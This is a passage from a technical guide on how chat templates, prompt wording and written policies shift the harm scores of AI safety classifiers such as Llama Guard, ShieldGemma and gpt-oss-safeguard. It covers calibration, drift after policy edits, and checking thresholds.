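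The next table compares the main methods, with results from moderation data where they exist.

| Method | Access needed | Passes per item | Resolution | Calibration | Ranking | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label token, no reasoning | Token probabilities | One | Fine, except where scores round to 0 or 1 | Usually overconfident; one temperature often fixes most of it | Best of three scores on general-purpose models | Very confident mistakes |
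| Category marginals | Token probabilities at every step | Many | Fine | Unknown | Better than scores from one output | Slow, and drops unlikely branches |
| Stated rating | Text only | One short output | A few values in practice | Better than the uncorrected label token on general-purpose models | Somewhat worse than the label token | Ties |
| Label token after a trace | Token probabilities | One long output | Often only 0 or 1 | ECE often close to the error rate | Weak when few false alarms are acceptable | The label repeats the trace's conclusion |
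| Agreement, no reasoning | Text and random sampling | Several short outputs | One more value than the number of samples | At best an estimate of the label-token score | Barely better than random with five samples | Ties at full agreement |
| Agreement across traces | Text and random sampling | Several long outputs | One more value than the number of samples | Better than the label token after a trace on most image questions | Depends on the task | Errors that every trace shares |
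| Second model on several scores | Token probabilities, stated ratings and labels | One short output and a small calculation | Fine | Fitted to labels | Best on texts, mixed on videos | Needs thousands of labels |

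## How the chat template and the wording change the score

A guard computes its score from the whole prompt, and the message is often only a small part of it. If x is the message and c is everything around it (the markup, the instructions and the policy), the harm score is

h = P(unsafe | c, x)

Many papers leave the prompt c out of the notation, as Liu and colleagues do for simplicity. Leaving it out does more harm when an operator stores scores without recording the prompt, because a change in markup or phrasing can move the score of the same message from 0.2 to 0.7, even if the rules stay the same.

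### Where errors enter a real template

Meta's template for Llama Guard 3 has the same parts as the first Llama Guard's: the instruction, the harm categories, the conversation and the format of the answer. The instruction and the answer format both name the role to judge. All four parts sit between a marker that opens the user's turn and a header that opens the assistant's turn, and the guard writes its verdict after that header. Code that gets any of this wrong usually still returns a number between 0 and 1.

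If the assistant header is missing, the most likely next token is the start of that header, and neither label has much probability. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, many templates add the header only when the code sets an option for it. Llama Guard 3's template seems to add it regardless, because the code that LuisVasquezBSC posted doesn't set that option and still finds the label in the expected position. Someone who adapts that code for another guard could omit the header without noticing.

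The line breaks that Llama Guard 3 generates before its label cause a similar error. In the Llama 3 format, two line breaks normally follow a header, but Llama Guard 3's template ends at the header, so the model generates them. LuisVasquezBSC points out that an earlier solution from the same forum reads the first generated position, which is always whitespace.

LuisVasquezBSC's own code has a smaller risk, which is that the prompt may begin with two start-of-text markers. The code converts the template to text and then tokenizes it. Many tokenizers add the marker automatically, so it appears twice if the template already includes one. The effect is probably small, but the prompt no longer matches the guard's training. Printing the first few token IDs shows whether the marker is duplicated.

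It is easy to score the wrong role because the ready-made template automatically selects whoever spoke last. If an engineer wants a score for the user's question but also passes in the chatbot's reply, the model scores the reply instead. In Meta's example about buying a tiger, the question is safe but the reply suggests stealing one, so this mistake changes the result from safe to unsafe.

A leading space can also make the code look up the wrong label token. Llama Guard 3 generates its label after line breaks, so the label has no leading space, while most labels that follow a colon do. The safest way to find the right token IDs is to run the guard on one harmful and one harmless message and record the label tokens it generates.

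Most of these errors show up in the total probability of the two labels before normalization, which is 1 minus the probability r of all other tokens. This total should be close to 1 for a dedicated guard used with its own template.

| Error | What the code reads | Total on the labels |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant header | The position where the header should start | Near 0 |
| Line breaks not added | The position of the line breaks | Near 0 |
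| Wrong form of one label | The right position but the wrong token | Near 0 when the guard writes that label, near 1 otherwise |
| Wrong role | The verdict on the wrong message | Near 1 |

The test messages should include both harmful and harmless ones, because code with the right ID for "safe" and the wrong one for "unsafe" will pass a test that uses only harmless messages. An exchange like the tiger example, whose two halves deserve opposite labels, will reveal a wrong role. The total can't reveal this error, because the guard is confident in its label for the wrong text.

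General-purpose models can have a low total even when the extraction code is right. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) asked seven vision-language models to answer with U for unsafe or S for safe. The average total was almost exactly 1 for Qwen3-VL-8B but only 0.59 for Llama 3.2 11B on one of the two benchmarks. A total that low is a reason to change the prompt.

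### The score for an empty message

A chat template itself biases the score, and one can measure this bias by sending the guard a message with no content. Liu and colleagues sent each guard a single space as the user's message. WildGuard gave "safe" a probability of 99.5%. Aegis-Guard-D, the stricter of two NVIDIA guards built on Llama Guard, gave it 29.4%, so it rated a blank message as more likely unsafe than safe.

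A single harmless word can change the score substantially. When the message was just the word "unsafe", the first Llama Guard's probability of "safe" fell from 75.5% to 18.2%, and Llama Guard 3's fell from 90.5% to 53.1%. WildGuard's fell only to 92.0%.

Contextual calibration tries to remove the lean by dividing each label's probability by the probability the same label gets for empty content, then rescaling so that the two sum to 1. In terms of the logit gap ("unsafe" minus "safe"), this is a subtraction:

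corrected gap = gap(message) − gap(empty)

For WildGuard, the gap for an empty message is log(0.005 / 0.995), or −5.3, so the correction adds 5.3 to every gap. This raises a harm score of 0.10 to 0.96. For Aegis-Guard-D, the gap for an empty message is +0.9, so the correction subtracts 0.9 from every gap and lowers a score of 0.10 to 0.04.

The method needs no labels, and Liu and colleagues recommend it for judging prompts. The next table shows its effect on ECE, averaged over seven sets of prompts and on ToxicChat alone. All figures are percentages.

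| Guard | P(safe) for a space | Average ECE: before | After | ToxicChat ECE: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-Guard-D | 29.4 | 22.7 | 21.7 | 20.5 | 9.5 |
| Aegis-Guard-P | 53.1 | 22.0 | 21.8 | 8.2 | 9.2 |
| Llama Guard | 75.5 | 28.5 | 25.8 | 11.0 | 7.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 14.5 | 21.7 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9 | 22.9 | 20.0 | 15.9 | 22.8 |
| WildGuard | 99.5 | 14.4 | 24.1 | 19.8 | 39.0 |

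Average ECE improves for every guard except WildGuard, but this overstates the method's benefit because two of the seven sets contain only harmful prompts. On those sets, any shift toward "unsafe" helps a guard that misses some of them. When those two sets are excluded, the correction makes average ECE slightly worse for Llama Guard 2 (20.7 to 22.0) and Llama Guard 3 (19.2 to 19.9). On ToxicChat, where about 13% of the prompts are harmful, it hurts all three guards that were at least 90% sure an empty message was safe.

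The likely reason is that contextual calibration assumes the right answer for empty content is 50%. That makes sense when the question is whether a film review is positive, but in moderation an empty message is harmless, and a guard that gives it a 99.5% chance of being harmless is right. Dividing out that confidence makes the guard flag nearly everything, which seems to have happened to WildGuard. Its ECE fell to 0.2% or less on the two all-harmful sets and rose to 58.7% on OpenAI's mostly harmless moderation data. Aegis-Guard-D's lean toward "unsafe", by contrast, was a mistake, and correcting it halved the error on ToxicChat.

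When the guards judged replies, the average improved for only two of nine, Aegis-Guard-D (from 26.1% to 19.0%) and the first Llama Guard (from 22.7% to 19.1%). MD-Judge's average worsened from 11.4% to 33.3%. Liu and colleagues suggest that a blank gives a poor estimate of a guard's lean when the input is a long exchange. The explanation about harmless blanks also fits, since MD-Judge gave an empty reply an 89% probability of being safe.

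A related method, batch calibration, estimates the lean from a batch of real unlabeled messages. It made the average ECE worse for all six guards on prompts, because it can't distinguish a guard's lean from the share of messages that really are harmful. On SimpleSafetyTests, where every prompt is harmful, it pushed scores down, and WildGuard's ECE rose from 4.4% to 25.2%. On traffic that is 95% harmless, it would push scores up.

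The empty-message score is mainly useful as a check on the template. If a guard classifies an empty message as unsafe, subtracting that bias from its scores is a reasonable first fix. If it classifies the message as safe, the bias may be harmless, and only labeled examples can show whether the scores need shifting.

### Leakage from the prompt to the reply

The user's prompt also affects the reply's score more than it should. Liu and colleagues took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts, replaced each reply with a space, and asked three versions of Llama Guard to judge the reply. Llama Guard 3's average probability of "safe" was 62.9% after safe prompts and 16.4% after unsafe ones. The averages were 62.1% and 29.0% for the first version, and 63.0% and 21.5% for the second. A blank reply can't be harmful, so the guards were in effect still judging the prompt.

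A blank reply is an unusual input, and a real reply gives the guard other text to base its score on. When Lek and colleagues moved the same safe reply from a safe prompt to an unsafe one, Llama Guard 3's harm score rose by 0.21 on average, less than half the shift with blank replies. Llama Guard 4's rose by 0.14, Granite Guardian's by 0.12 and LLaDA-Guard's by 0.10.

The leakage changes many verdicts. The share of safe replies labeled "unsafe" rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 21 for Llama Guard 3. It rose by less than half a point for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which have separate templates for prompts and replies. ShieldGemma may be stable partly because its scores are generally low, which leaves most safe replies far from the threshold. That explanation fits NemoGuard less well, because its verdicts on replies are about as accurate as those of the guards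 that leak. These are only two guards, and they differ from the rest in training as well as templates.

The prompt should sometimes affect a reply's score. "Yes, about two spoonfuls" is harmless after a question about sugar and dangerous after one about poison. The influence becomes a problem when a chatbot refuses a harmful request and the guard flags the safe reply because of the unsafe prompt. An operator can check for this by scoring a few dozen refusals after harmful prompts and the same texts after harmless ones. If the scores differ a lot, a threshold tuned on ordinary conversations will produce false alarms on refusals of harmful requests.

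### Fifteen wordings of one question

Weng and colleagues ran the largest test of wording. They wrote 15 versions of the same safety question for their seven vision-language models, which have 4 to 30 billion parameters. Five versions ask for only the label, five allow a short explanation after it, and five allow an explanation in a set format. The label always comes first, so the code reads the same position each time and applies two-label normalization. The models judged 2,037 images from UnsafeBench and 4,031 image-question pairs from HoliSafe-Bench, for a total of 14 combinations of model and benchmark.

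The versions differ about as much as two engineers' prompts would. For example, the instruction in one is to classify the pair as unsafe or safe, and in another it is to give a binary safety judgment. Yet the standard deviation of an item's 15 scores averaged between 0.16 and 0.30, depending on the combination. An item that scores 0.25 with half of the prompts and 0.75 with the other half has a standard deviation of 0.25. Differences among prompts with the same output format made up 87% of the variation, so most of it came from the phrasing.

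The scores were also overconfident. Across the 14 combinations, the prompt with the median NLL gave an average confidence 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points above its accuracy. In every combination, that prompt had a worse NLL than giving every item a score of 0.5.

Items whose scores varied more had more wrong verdicts. For Qwen3-VL-8B on UnsafeBench, 17% of verdicts were wrong in the most stable tenth of items and 46% in the least stable tenth. Part of this link is automatic, because if an item's 15 verdicts split nine to six, at least 40% are wrong whichever label is correct. Choosing items for human review by how much their scores varied worked less well than choosing them by how close their average score was to 0.5.

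### Averaging over wordings

Averaging the 15 scores fixes much of this problem and needs no labels. The average had a lower NLL than the best single prompt in 13 of 14 combinations and a lower ECE in 10 of 14, even though Weng and colleagues used the test labels to choose that prompt. For Gemma 3 12B on UnsafeBench, the best single prompt had an NLL of 1.72 and the average had 0.65.

This is mostly because an average is rarely extreme. Suppose three prompts give a harmful item scores of 0.01, 0.60 and 0.90. Their NLL penalties are 4.61, 0.51 and 0.11, which average 1.74. The mean score is 0.50, with a penalty of only 0.69. Because −log p is convex, the penalty of the mean can never exceed the mean of the penalties. This doesn't guarantee that the average will beat the best single prompt, so the result of 13 out of 14 is informative.

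It is better to average the probabilities than the logits. In the example, the mean logit gives a score of 0.34 and a penalty of 1.08, because the one very confident prompt dominates the average. Weng and colleagues compared 13 ways to aggregate the scores. The plain mean of probabilities had the lowest NLL in 12 of 14 combinations, and the mean logit was among the worse methods.

The gain is smaller for ranking. The average had a better AUROC than about 8 or 9 of the 15 prompts in a typical combination, so it was only slightly better than a prompt picked at random. An operator who only needs to sort a review queue may gain little from the extra computation.

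Three prompts give most of the benefit of fifteen. A typical set of three achieved 60% of the improvement in NLL from one prompt to fifteen, while five achieved 76% and seven achieved 83%. Each prompt needs its own forward pass, but if the text that varies comes after the content, the server can reuse the computation for everything before the varying text.

Even the average of 15 gave poor probabilities. On UnsafeBench's test images, it had an NLL of 0.624, against 0.666 for a constant score of 0.403, the share of unsafe images in the benchmark's training data. On HoliSafe-Bench, the same constant did better than the average, with an NLL of 0.685 against 0.743, even though a constant can't rank anything.

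### What labels change

With labeled data, one well-chosen prompt can beat the average score from 15 prompts. Weng and colleagues used 8,109 labeled training images from UnsafeBench to choose a prompt and a correction together. They tried each of the 15 prompts with temperature scaling, Platt scaling (which multiplies the logit gap by one fitted number and adds another), isotonic regression (which fits a rising step function), and no correction. They fitted a correction to the average score in the same way, then applied both methods unchanged to the two benchmarks. The table gives averages over the seven models.

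| Score | Passes per item | UnsafeBench: NLL | ECE | HoliSafe-Bench: NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15, no correction | 15 | 0.624 | 0.109 | 0.743 | 0.163 |
| One prompt, chosen and corrected | 1 | 0.546 | 0.042 | 0.680 | 0.133 |
| Average of 15, corrected | 15 | 0.566 | 0.049 | 0.651 | 0.097 |

On new images from the benchmark that supplied the labels, the single prompt had a lower NLL than the corrected average for all seven models. On the other benchmark, the corrected average had the lower NLL for six of the seven, although Gemma alone accounts for about half of the difference in the mean. An operator whose labels come from the same traffic the guard will see can therefore use a single prompt. An operator who expects the traffic to change has some reason to use several.

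For the single prompt, the search selected Platt scaling for five models and isotonic regression for two. For the average, it selected Platt scaling for all seven. It never selected temperature scaling. Platt scaling and isotonic regression can both shift scores up or down as well as spread them out, which would be useful if each wording has its own bias toward higher or lower scores.

Choosing a prompt by its raw NLL can select a very poor one. For Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma, the prompt with the lowest NLL on the training images had a worse-than-chance AUROC on them (0.43 and 0.37, respectively). That prompt made far more errors than a typical one (59% against 31% for Qwen), but its NLL was lower because it made them with less confidence, and NLL penalizes confident errors heavily. Checking AUROC first would have ruled it out.

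Improving the probabilities didn't make thresholds transfer between datasets either. Weng and colleagues set each threshold to flag at most 5% of the safe training images. On HoliSafe-Bench, the uncorrected scores then flagged between 16% and 17% of the safe items. The corrected average flagged 17%, and the corrected score from a single prompt flagged nearly 20%.

All seven were general models that judged images, with no special training in moderation. A dedicated guard has usually been trained on thousands of examples in one template. Small changes in the instructions might not affect its scores, or the scores might become erratic as soon as the prompt differs from its training data. Averaging over rewordings is therefore untested on dedicated guards, where most operators would use it, and an operator should compare it with the guard's official template before running extra passes.

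### Guards under each other's templates

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) provides the closest evidence on dedicated guards. Young tested five guards on 1,445 prompts with seven prompt templates, six from different guards and one minimal and generic. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Guard | Own template | Lowest | Highest | Range in points |
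|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 85.8 | 85.8 | 86.8 | 1.0 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 81.1 | 81.1 | 82.3 | 1.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.2 | 59.1 | 62.4 | 3.3 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 60.4 | 54.3 | 61.1 | 6.8 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.2 | 48.6 | 69.3 | 20.7 |

Oddly, no guard did best with its own template, and Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian did worst with theirs. These differences are close to noise, because a second run can apparently change accuracy by half a point or more. In Young's main test, Qwen3Guard's accuracy was 85.3% and ShieldGemma's was 62.4%. Young interprets the small ranges as a sign that the two guards have learned general ideas of harm. The software may also have kept wrapping each swapped prompt in the guard's official template, which would make the seven conditions more alike than they look.

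ShieldGemma's range of 20.7 points is also hard to interpret. A guard should flag 935 of the 1,445 prompts, so flagging everything would give an accuracy of 65%. ShieldGemma 2B flags too little at a threshold of 0.5, so a template that only raised its scores would raise its accuracy on this data. The swap may have changed how well the model ranks prompts, or it may only have shifted the scores, which a new threshold could correct. Young recorded only verdicts, so we can't tell which happened.

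For the same reason, Qwen3Guard's stable accuracy doesn't show that its scores are stable. If a new template lowered every "unsafe" score from 0.98 to 0.70, the verdicts would stay the same, but an operator with a threshold of 0.9 would flag nothing. Young's software could not recognize a verdict in 13% to 21% of Nemotron's outputs, a more basic problem that the total probability on the label tokens would show directly.

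### Swapping the order of the labels

When the labels are letters, their order can change which kind of mistake a model makes more often. In Safety-Flag, (A) means flag and (B) means leave alone. Hu swapped the two for four general-purpose models on three datasets and compared the false-alarm and miss rates in each of the 12 cases. In four cases, the model went from having a higher false-alarm rate to having a higher miss rate, or the reverse. All four were among the six cases involving Gemma 2 9B or OLMo 2 7B.

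This casts some doubt on the models' reputations. OLMo missed 54% of the harmful items with the original order, but part of its apparent leniency may be a tendency to choose the letter B.

Rewording the instructions while keeping the order preserved the direction in 11 of the 12 cases. But Weng and colleagues note that the rewording still changed false-alarm rates by up to 48 percentage points, so a threshold chosen for one wording can become useless with another, even when the model keeps the same general tendency.

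An operator can cancel a constant preference for one letter by running both orders and averaging the logit gaps. Suppose the content of a message supports flagging with a logit gap of 1.0, and the model's preference for A adds 1.5 to that letter's logit. When A means flag, the gap is 2.5 and the harm score is 0.92. When B means flag, the gap is −0.5 and the score is 0.38. The mean gap is 1.0, which gives 0.73, the score without the preference. Averaging the logits makes sense here because the same preference is added in one order and subtracted in the other, whereas the errors of 15 rewordings have no such symmetry. This requires a second forward pass, and the cancellation is only approximate if the preference varies with the content.

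## How the written policy changes the score

A guard's score should not change when only the markup changes, but it often should when the policy changes, because one policy can allow a message that another bans.

### A changed rule or a drifting score

When an edit changes a rule, the right answer changes for some messages, and their scores should change too. But scores can also move for messages whose right answer is the same under both versions of the policy, which is an error called drift.

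Suppose an online marketplace bans the sale of weapons and later extends the ban to kitchen knives. Four listings might score as follows:

| Listing | Correct label before | Correct label after | Score before | Score after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chef's knife | allowed | banned | 0.15 | 0.85 | Correct change |
| Bread knife | allowed | banned | 0.10 | 0.12 | Missed change |
| Bicycle | allowed | allowed | 0.02 | 0.20 | Drift |
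| Handgun | banned | banned | 0.97 | 0.80 | Drift |

At a threshold of 0.5, the drift changes neither verdict. At 0.1, it causes the guard model to wrongly flag the bicycle example, and at 0.9 it causes the model to miss the handgun example.

To measure drift, an operator can take labeled items whose correct label is the same under both texts, score each one twice, and compare the logit gaps:

shift = gap under the new policy − gap under the old policy

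If every item shifts by about the same amount, moving the threshold by that amount restores the old behavior. If the shifts vary a lot, the edit has changed the ranking, and no single threshold change will restore the old behavior. In the table, the bicycle's gap rises by 2.5 and the handgun's falls by 2.1.

Borderline items make this test harder to interpret. A letter opener may still be allowed under the new rule, but reviewers would now hesitate over it, so a rise in its score from 0.05 to 0.20 could be correct. The test works best with items that the edit clearly doesn't affect. If the edit only rewords the policy, any item can be used.

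A guard that ignores the policy would show no drift, so the test also needs items whose correct label changes with the policy. Alibaba trained YuFeng-XGuard, its guard with one token per category, on both kinds of item. According to *YuFeng-XGuard*, a larger model wrote new rules for existing examples. Some rules reversed the original label, while others widened a category without covering the example, so its label stayed the same.

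### What each guard's score refers to

Guards take their policies in different forms, and the form determines what the score is supposed to estimate.

| Guard | Policy in the prompt | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | An editable list of categories | The content fits at least one listed category |
| ShieldGemma | One rule | The content breaks that rule |
| Granite Guardian | One risk definition, which the user can write | The content is harmful under that definition |
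| YuFeng-XGuard | Built-in categories plus added or edited rules | The chosen category is the best single description |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | A policy of any length | The content breaks the policy, given one reasoning trace |

Llama Guard's first token covers the whole list of categories, as Padhi and colleagues note. If an operator deletes a category, the score should fall for messages that break only that category. If it stays high, the guard is probably relying on its training instead of the list. Wang and Li let operators choose the active categories for each request to their guard. Their example thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 stay the same whichever categories are active, even though a score for two categories covers fewer kinds of violation than a score for ten.

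ShieldGemma's score covers only the rule in the prompt, so it can't serve as a general harm score. Padhi and colleagues gave it only its "dangerous content" rule in all their tests. On OpenAI's moderation data, which also includes sexual content and hate, the 9B model had an F1 of 0.23. In *ShieldGemma*, Google's developers instead asked about each of the dataset's harms separately, used the highest score, and got an F1 of 0.82. Part of the gap comes from the threshold, since Google reports F1 at the best threshold. But the choice of threshold doesn't affect AUROC, which was only 0.72 with the single rule, compared with 0.92 for Llama Guard 3 8B in the same tests.

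Google's formula also adds two settings to two-label normalization:

harm score = (p_yes^(1/T) + α) / (p_yes^(1/T) + p_no^(1/T) + 2α)

T is a temperature, and α pulls the score toward 0.5 when both labels are unlikely. With T = 1 and α = 0.01, probabilities of 0.0002 for "Yes" and 0.0001 for "No" give a score of 0.50, instead of 0.67 with α = 0. Google's published results use T = 1 and α = 0, which is plain two-label normalization. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), which describes the image version, keeps the formula and the limit of one policy per request.

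Granite Guardian's template accepts a new definition, but its closing question is still whether the message is "harmful" based on that definition. That wording suits a ban on threats better than a shop's ban on mentioning competitors. A harmless message that breaks a rule like the shop's may therefore score too low. An operator can check for this by scoring a few obvious violations.

YuFeng-XGuard's prompt lists its built-in categories by name only, because the model learned their definitions in training. An operator can add definitions that widen or narrow a category. In one published example, the operator narrows the terrorism category to content that glorifies the leaders of recognized terrorist organizations. Under this definition, the guard labels a text that sympathizes with an armed group as safe, with a probability of only 0.45. The other 0.55 is spread over the risk categories, so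 a harm score of 1 − p(safe) would flag the text at a threshold of 0.5.

That 0.55 may be correct. The guard has a separate category for extremist ideology, which the operator didn't edit, and the text may still fit it. When categories overlap, narrowing one may not be enough to permit the content. The probabilities of all the categories would show whether the remaining risk is on the edited category or on those that overlap with it.

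OpenAI recommends repeatedly revising the policy given to gpt-oss-safeguard to improve results. The label token mostly repeats the conclusion of the reasoning trace, so a single run may not show that an edit has made the model less certain about a case. Comparing two versions of a policy therefore requires sampling several traces with each.

### Ten rules together or one at a time

An operator with ten rules can put them all in one prompt and get one score, or ask about each rule separately and combine the ten scores. The two results can differ even if every score is perfectly calibrated.

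Let pᵢ be the probability that a message breaks rule i. The probability that it breaks at least one rule must lie between two limits:

max pᵢ ≤ P(at least one) ≤ Σ pᵢ

If each of ten rules has a 0.1 probability of being violated, the probability that at least one is violated can be anywhere from 0.1 to 1, depending on how the violations overlap. The usual formula, 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), gives 0.65, but it is correct only if the violations are independent.

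With two rules, the errors look like this:

| Relation between the rules | Rule A | Rule B | Both broken | Correct score | Maximum | "At least one" formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken together or not at all | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Partial overlap | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Never broken together | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.70 |

The first row could describe a message with a word that is either a slur or a friendly joke. If it is a slur, the message breaks the rules on both hate speech and harassment, so the formula counts the same doubt twice. In the last row, someone offers "a clean piece, no papers", which could mean a gun or a stolen watch. The message almost certainly breaks a rule, but the maximum is below 0.5 because it isn't clear which one.

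The rules in real policies partly overlap. In Google's test data for ShieldGemma, human raters found that 141 items, about 8% of the harmful ones, broke more than one rule. A model's answers can overlap much more. When Google tested GPT-4 on the same data, the model also classified 76% of the hate speech as harassment. Multiplying the scores for overlapping rules as if they were independent would count much of the evidence twice.

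The formula also gives higher scores when a policy has more rules. If a harmless message scores 0.02 on every rule, the combined score is 0.18 with ten rules and 0.64 with fifty. The maximum stays at 0.02 in this example, but adding rules can still increase false alarms. If each rule wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, flagging on the maximum can wrongly flag up to 10% of them with ten rules.

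A single score for the whole policy avoids the problem of combining one-rule scores, but it comes from a different prompt, which may push scores up or down. The two approaches can be checked against each other, because the whole-policy score should never be lower than the highest one-rule score unless an exception elsewhere in the policy permits the content. If it is often lower without such an exception, at least one set of scores is wrong.

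Some systems combine the approaches. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tests Shieldstral, a small guard that accepts new policies, on posts from the social network Bluesky. Each of ten calls includes the full policy but asks about only one harm label. The post counts as safe if all ten scores are below 0.5, and otherwise it gets the label with the highest score. Every call therefore includes the policy's exceptions, but the offer of a gun or a watch would still pass.

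A safer approach is to give each rule its own threshold, set to limit that rule's false alarms. If each of ten rules flags at most 0.1% of harmless messages, together they flag at most 1%, however much they overlap. An operator who needs one probability can fit a small model to the ten scores, using labels for whether the message broke any rule. The operator can also use the whole-policy score to flag messages and the one-rule scores only to choose which team reviews them.

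ShieldGemma's text template puts the message before the rule, so ten calls that check one message against different rules can share most of their computation. Google recommends sharing computation this way when checking one image against several policies.

### Rewording the policy without changing it

Rewording the policy is the cleanest test for drift because the correct labels stay the same. When Hu reworded the Safety-Flag instructions, the direction of error stayed the same in 11 of 12 model-dataset combinations, but its size sometimes changed a lot. For example, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 97% of the harmless prompts in XSTest with the original wording and 49% with the new wording.

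| Model | Largest change in false-alarm rate | Largest change in miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3 points | 4 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 points | 5 points |
| OLMo 2 7B | 12 points | 30 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48 points | 3 points |

The new wording improved Llama's accuracy on XSTest from about 52% to 75%, so drift isn't always harmful. Qwen's small changes suggest that some models are much more stable than others, but one rewording per model is too little evidence to establish that. Hu didn't measure calibration with the new wording.

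*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested more wordings with a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judge labeled replies from six chatbots to 400 harmful requests. All 12 prompts defined harm as specific, usable information that enables the harmful behavior. Half called for a separate assessment of each claim, and the other half called for an overall judgment. Half of each group also described the judge as an expert, and each of the four combinations had three wordings.

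The share of DeepSeek V3's replies that the judge classified as harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the prompt. Wording alone accounted for most of this range. With the expert description and claim-by-claim assessment, the three wordings gave 13.3%, 15.3% and 33.3%. For GPT-4.1, the range over all 12 prompts was only 2.1 percentage points.

Most of the instability came from copyright requests, which made up a quarter of the test. The harmful share in that category moved by 39.6 points between prompts, while no other category moved by more than 5.4. Averaged over the six chatbots, the overall rate ranged from about 5.7% to 17.6%, and copyright can account for roughly 10 of those 12 points.

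The shared definition probably explains this. Bomb-making instructions clearly enable harmful behavior, but it's much less clear whether a page of copied song lyrics does. When a rule leaves the answer open, small differences in wording can determine it. In that case, a more precise rule would help, while averaging over prompts would only average several interpretations. Zhang had no human labels, so the results don't show which prompt was most accurate.

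### Several policies and edited rules

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard with several policies in the same prompt. A verdict counted as correct only if the model classified the text correctly under every policy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives these results:

| Model | Correct under all policies |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal safety model | 52.2% |
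| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 32.1% |

Training on policies clearly helped, since both guards beat the general models they came from by more than 11 points. Most individual verdicts could still be right with a score of 46.3%. If errors were independent, a model with 86% accuracy on each policy would get all five of five policies right about 46% of the time. With ten policies, it would need about 93% accuracy on each to do the same. OpenAI doesn't report the number of policies or the results for the same texts with one policy at a time, so we can't tell whether combining the policies caused any of the errors.

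The tests in *YuFeng-XGuard* are closer to an ordinary policy edit. When an online shop added new rules, gpt-oss-safeguard 20B caught 64% of the violations, and 99% of its flags were correct. A second test widened or narrowed existing categories:

| Model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 0.95 | 0.52 |
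| Qwen3-32B without reasoning | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B without reasoning | 0.04 | 0.50 |

If a model's flags are unrelated to the right answers, its precision equals the share of violations in the test. Two of the models have a precision of 0.50 despite very different recall, which suggests that about half of the items were violations. If so, gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly flagged about 88% of the allowed items, and YuFeng-XGuard about 48%. One likely reason is that the models kept flagging content that a narrowed rule now permitted, like the bread knife in the marketplace example.

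The two tests also suggest different thresholds for gpt-oss-safeguard, a lower one for the shop's new rules, where it flagged too little, and a higher one for the edited categories, where it flagged too much. The tests used different content, so the policy may not be the only cause of this difference. YuFeng-XGuard's own developers built both tests.

### Calibration under custom policies

All of these results concern verdicts. No published study appears to have measured a guard's calibration on the same items before and after a policy edit.

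The closest evidence is in *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026), which tested guards on three benchmarks with unfamiliar kinds of input. Two of them supply a policy with each case, and the third contains logs of AI agents' actions. Every public guard had an ECE above 30 percentage points on at least one benchmark, much worse than the averages of 9 to 14 points that Lek and colleagues found for newer guards on standard benchmarks. But the policies came with different content and formats, so the higher error can't be attributed to the policy text alone.

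Pham and colleagues also trained a small Qwen3Guard model to give better confidence scores, using 1,000 safety cases rewritten in several formats, such as a prompt, a conversation and an agent's log. For each version, they compared the model's confidence with the average probability it gave the correct label in the other versions. If the confidence was 0.95 and that average was 0.60, training penalized the excess. Overconfidence was penalized more than underconfidence.

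This reduced average ECE across the three benchmarks by 35.4 points. Average F1 also rose by 45.1 points, so much of the ECE improvement probably came from better verdicts. The score comes from a small classifier on top of the guard, so the result doesn't show how well label-token scores would do. The same training could use several wordings of one policy instead of several formats. That would target drift directly, but Pham and colleagues didn't test it.

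*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a much larger benchmark of policy-based moderation, doesn't measure calibration. It contains more than 100,000 test items built from over 150 official policies in areas such as finance, law and education. Kang, Chen and colleagues used it to compare 19 guards by F1, recall and false-alarm rate. They didn't use score-based metrics because some commercial guards return no scores, and because they saw no clear evidence that the other guards' token probabilities were calibrated.

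### Checking a threshold after an edit

Until such measurements exist, an operator should treat a threshold as belonging to one model, one template and one policy text. After editing the policy, the operator can check the threshold in six steps:

1. Keep the old text, and store the versions of the model, template and policy with every score.
2. Relabel the test items that the edited rule could affect. Then separate the items whose correct label changed from those whose label stayed the same.
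3. Score all the items under both texts, with the model and template unchanged.
4. For items with the same label, calculate the shift in the logit gap and count the verdicts that changed in each direction. For items with a new label, check that the scores moved the right way and crossed the threshold.
5. Run both texts on a sample of recent traffic and read the messages that got different verdicts.
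6. Choose the threshold again on the relabeled items, and refit any temperature or other correction.

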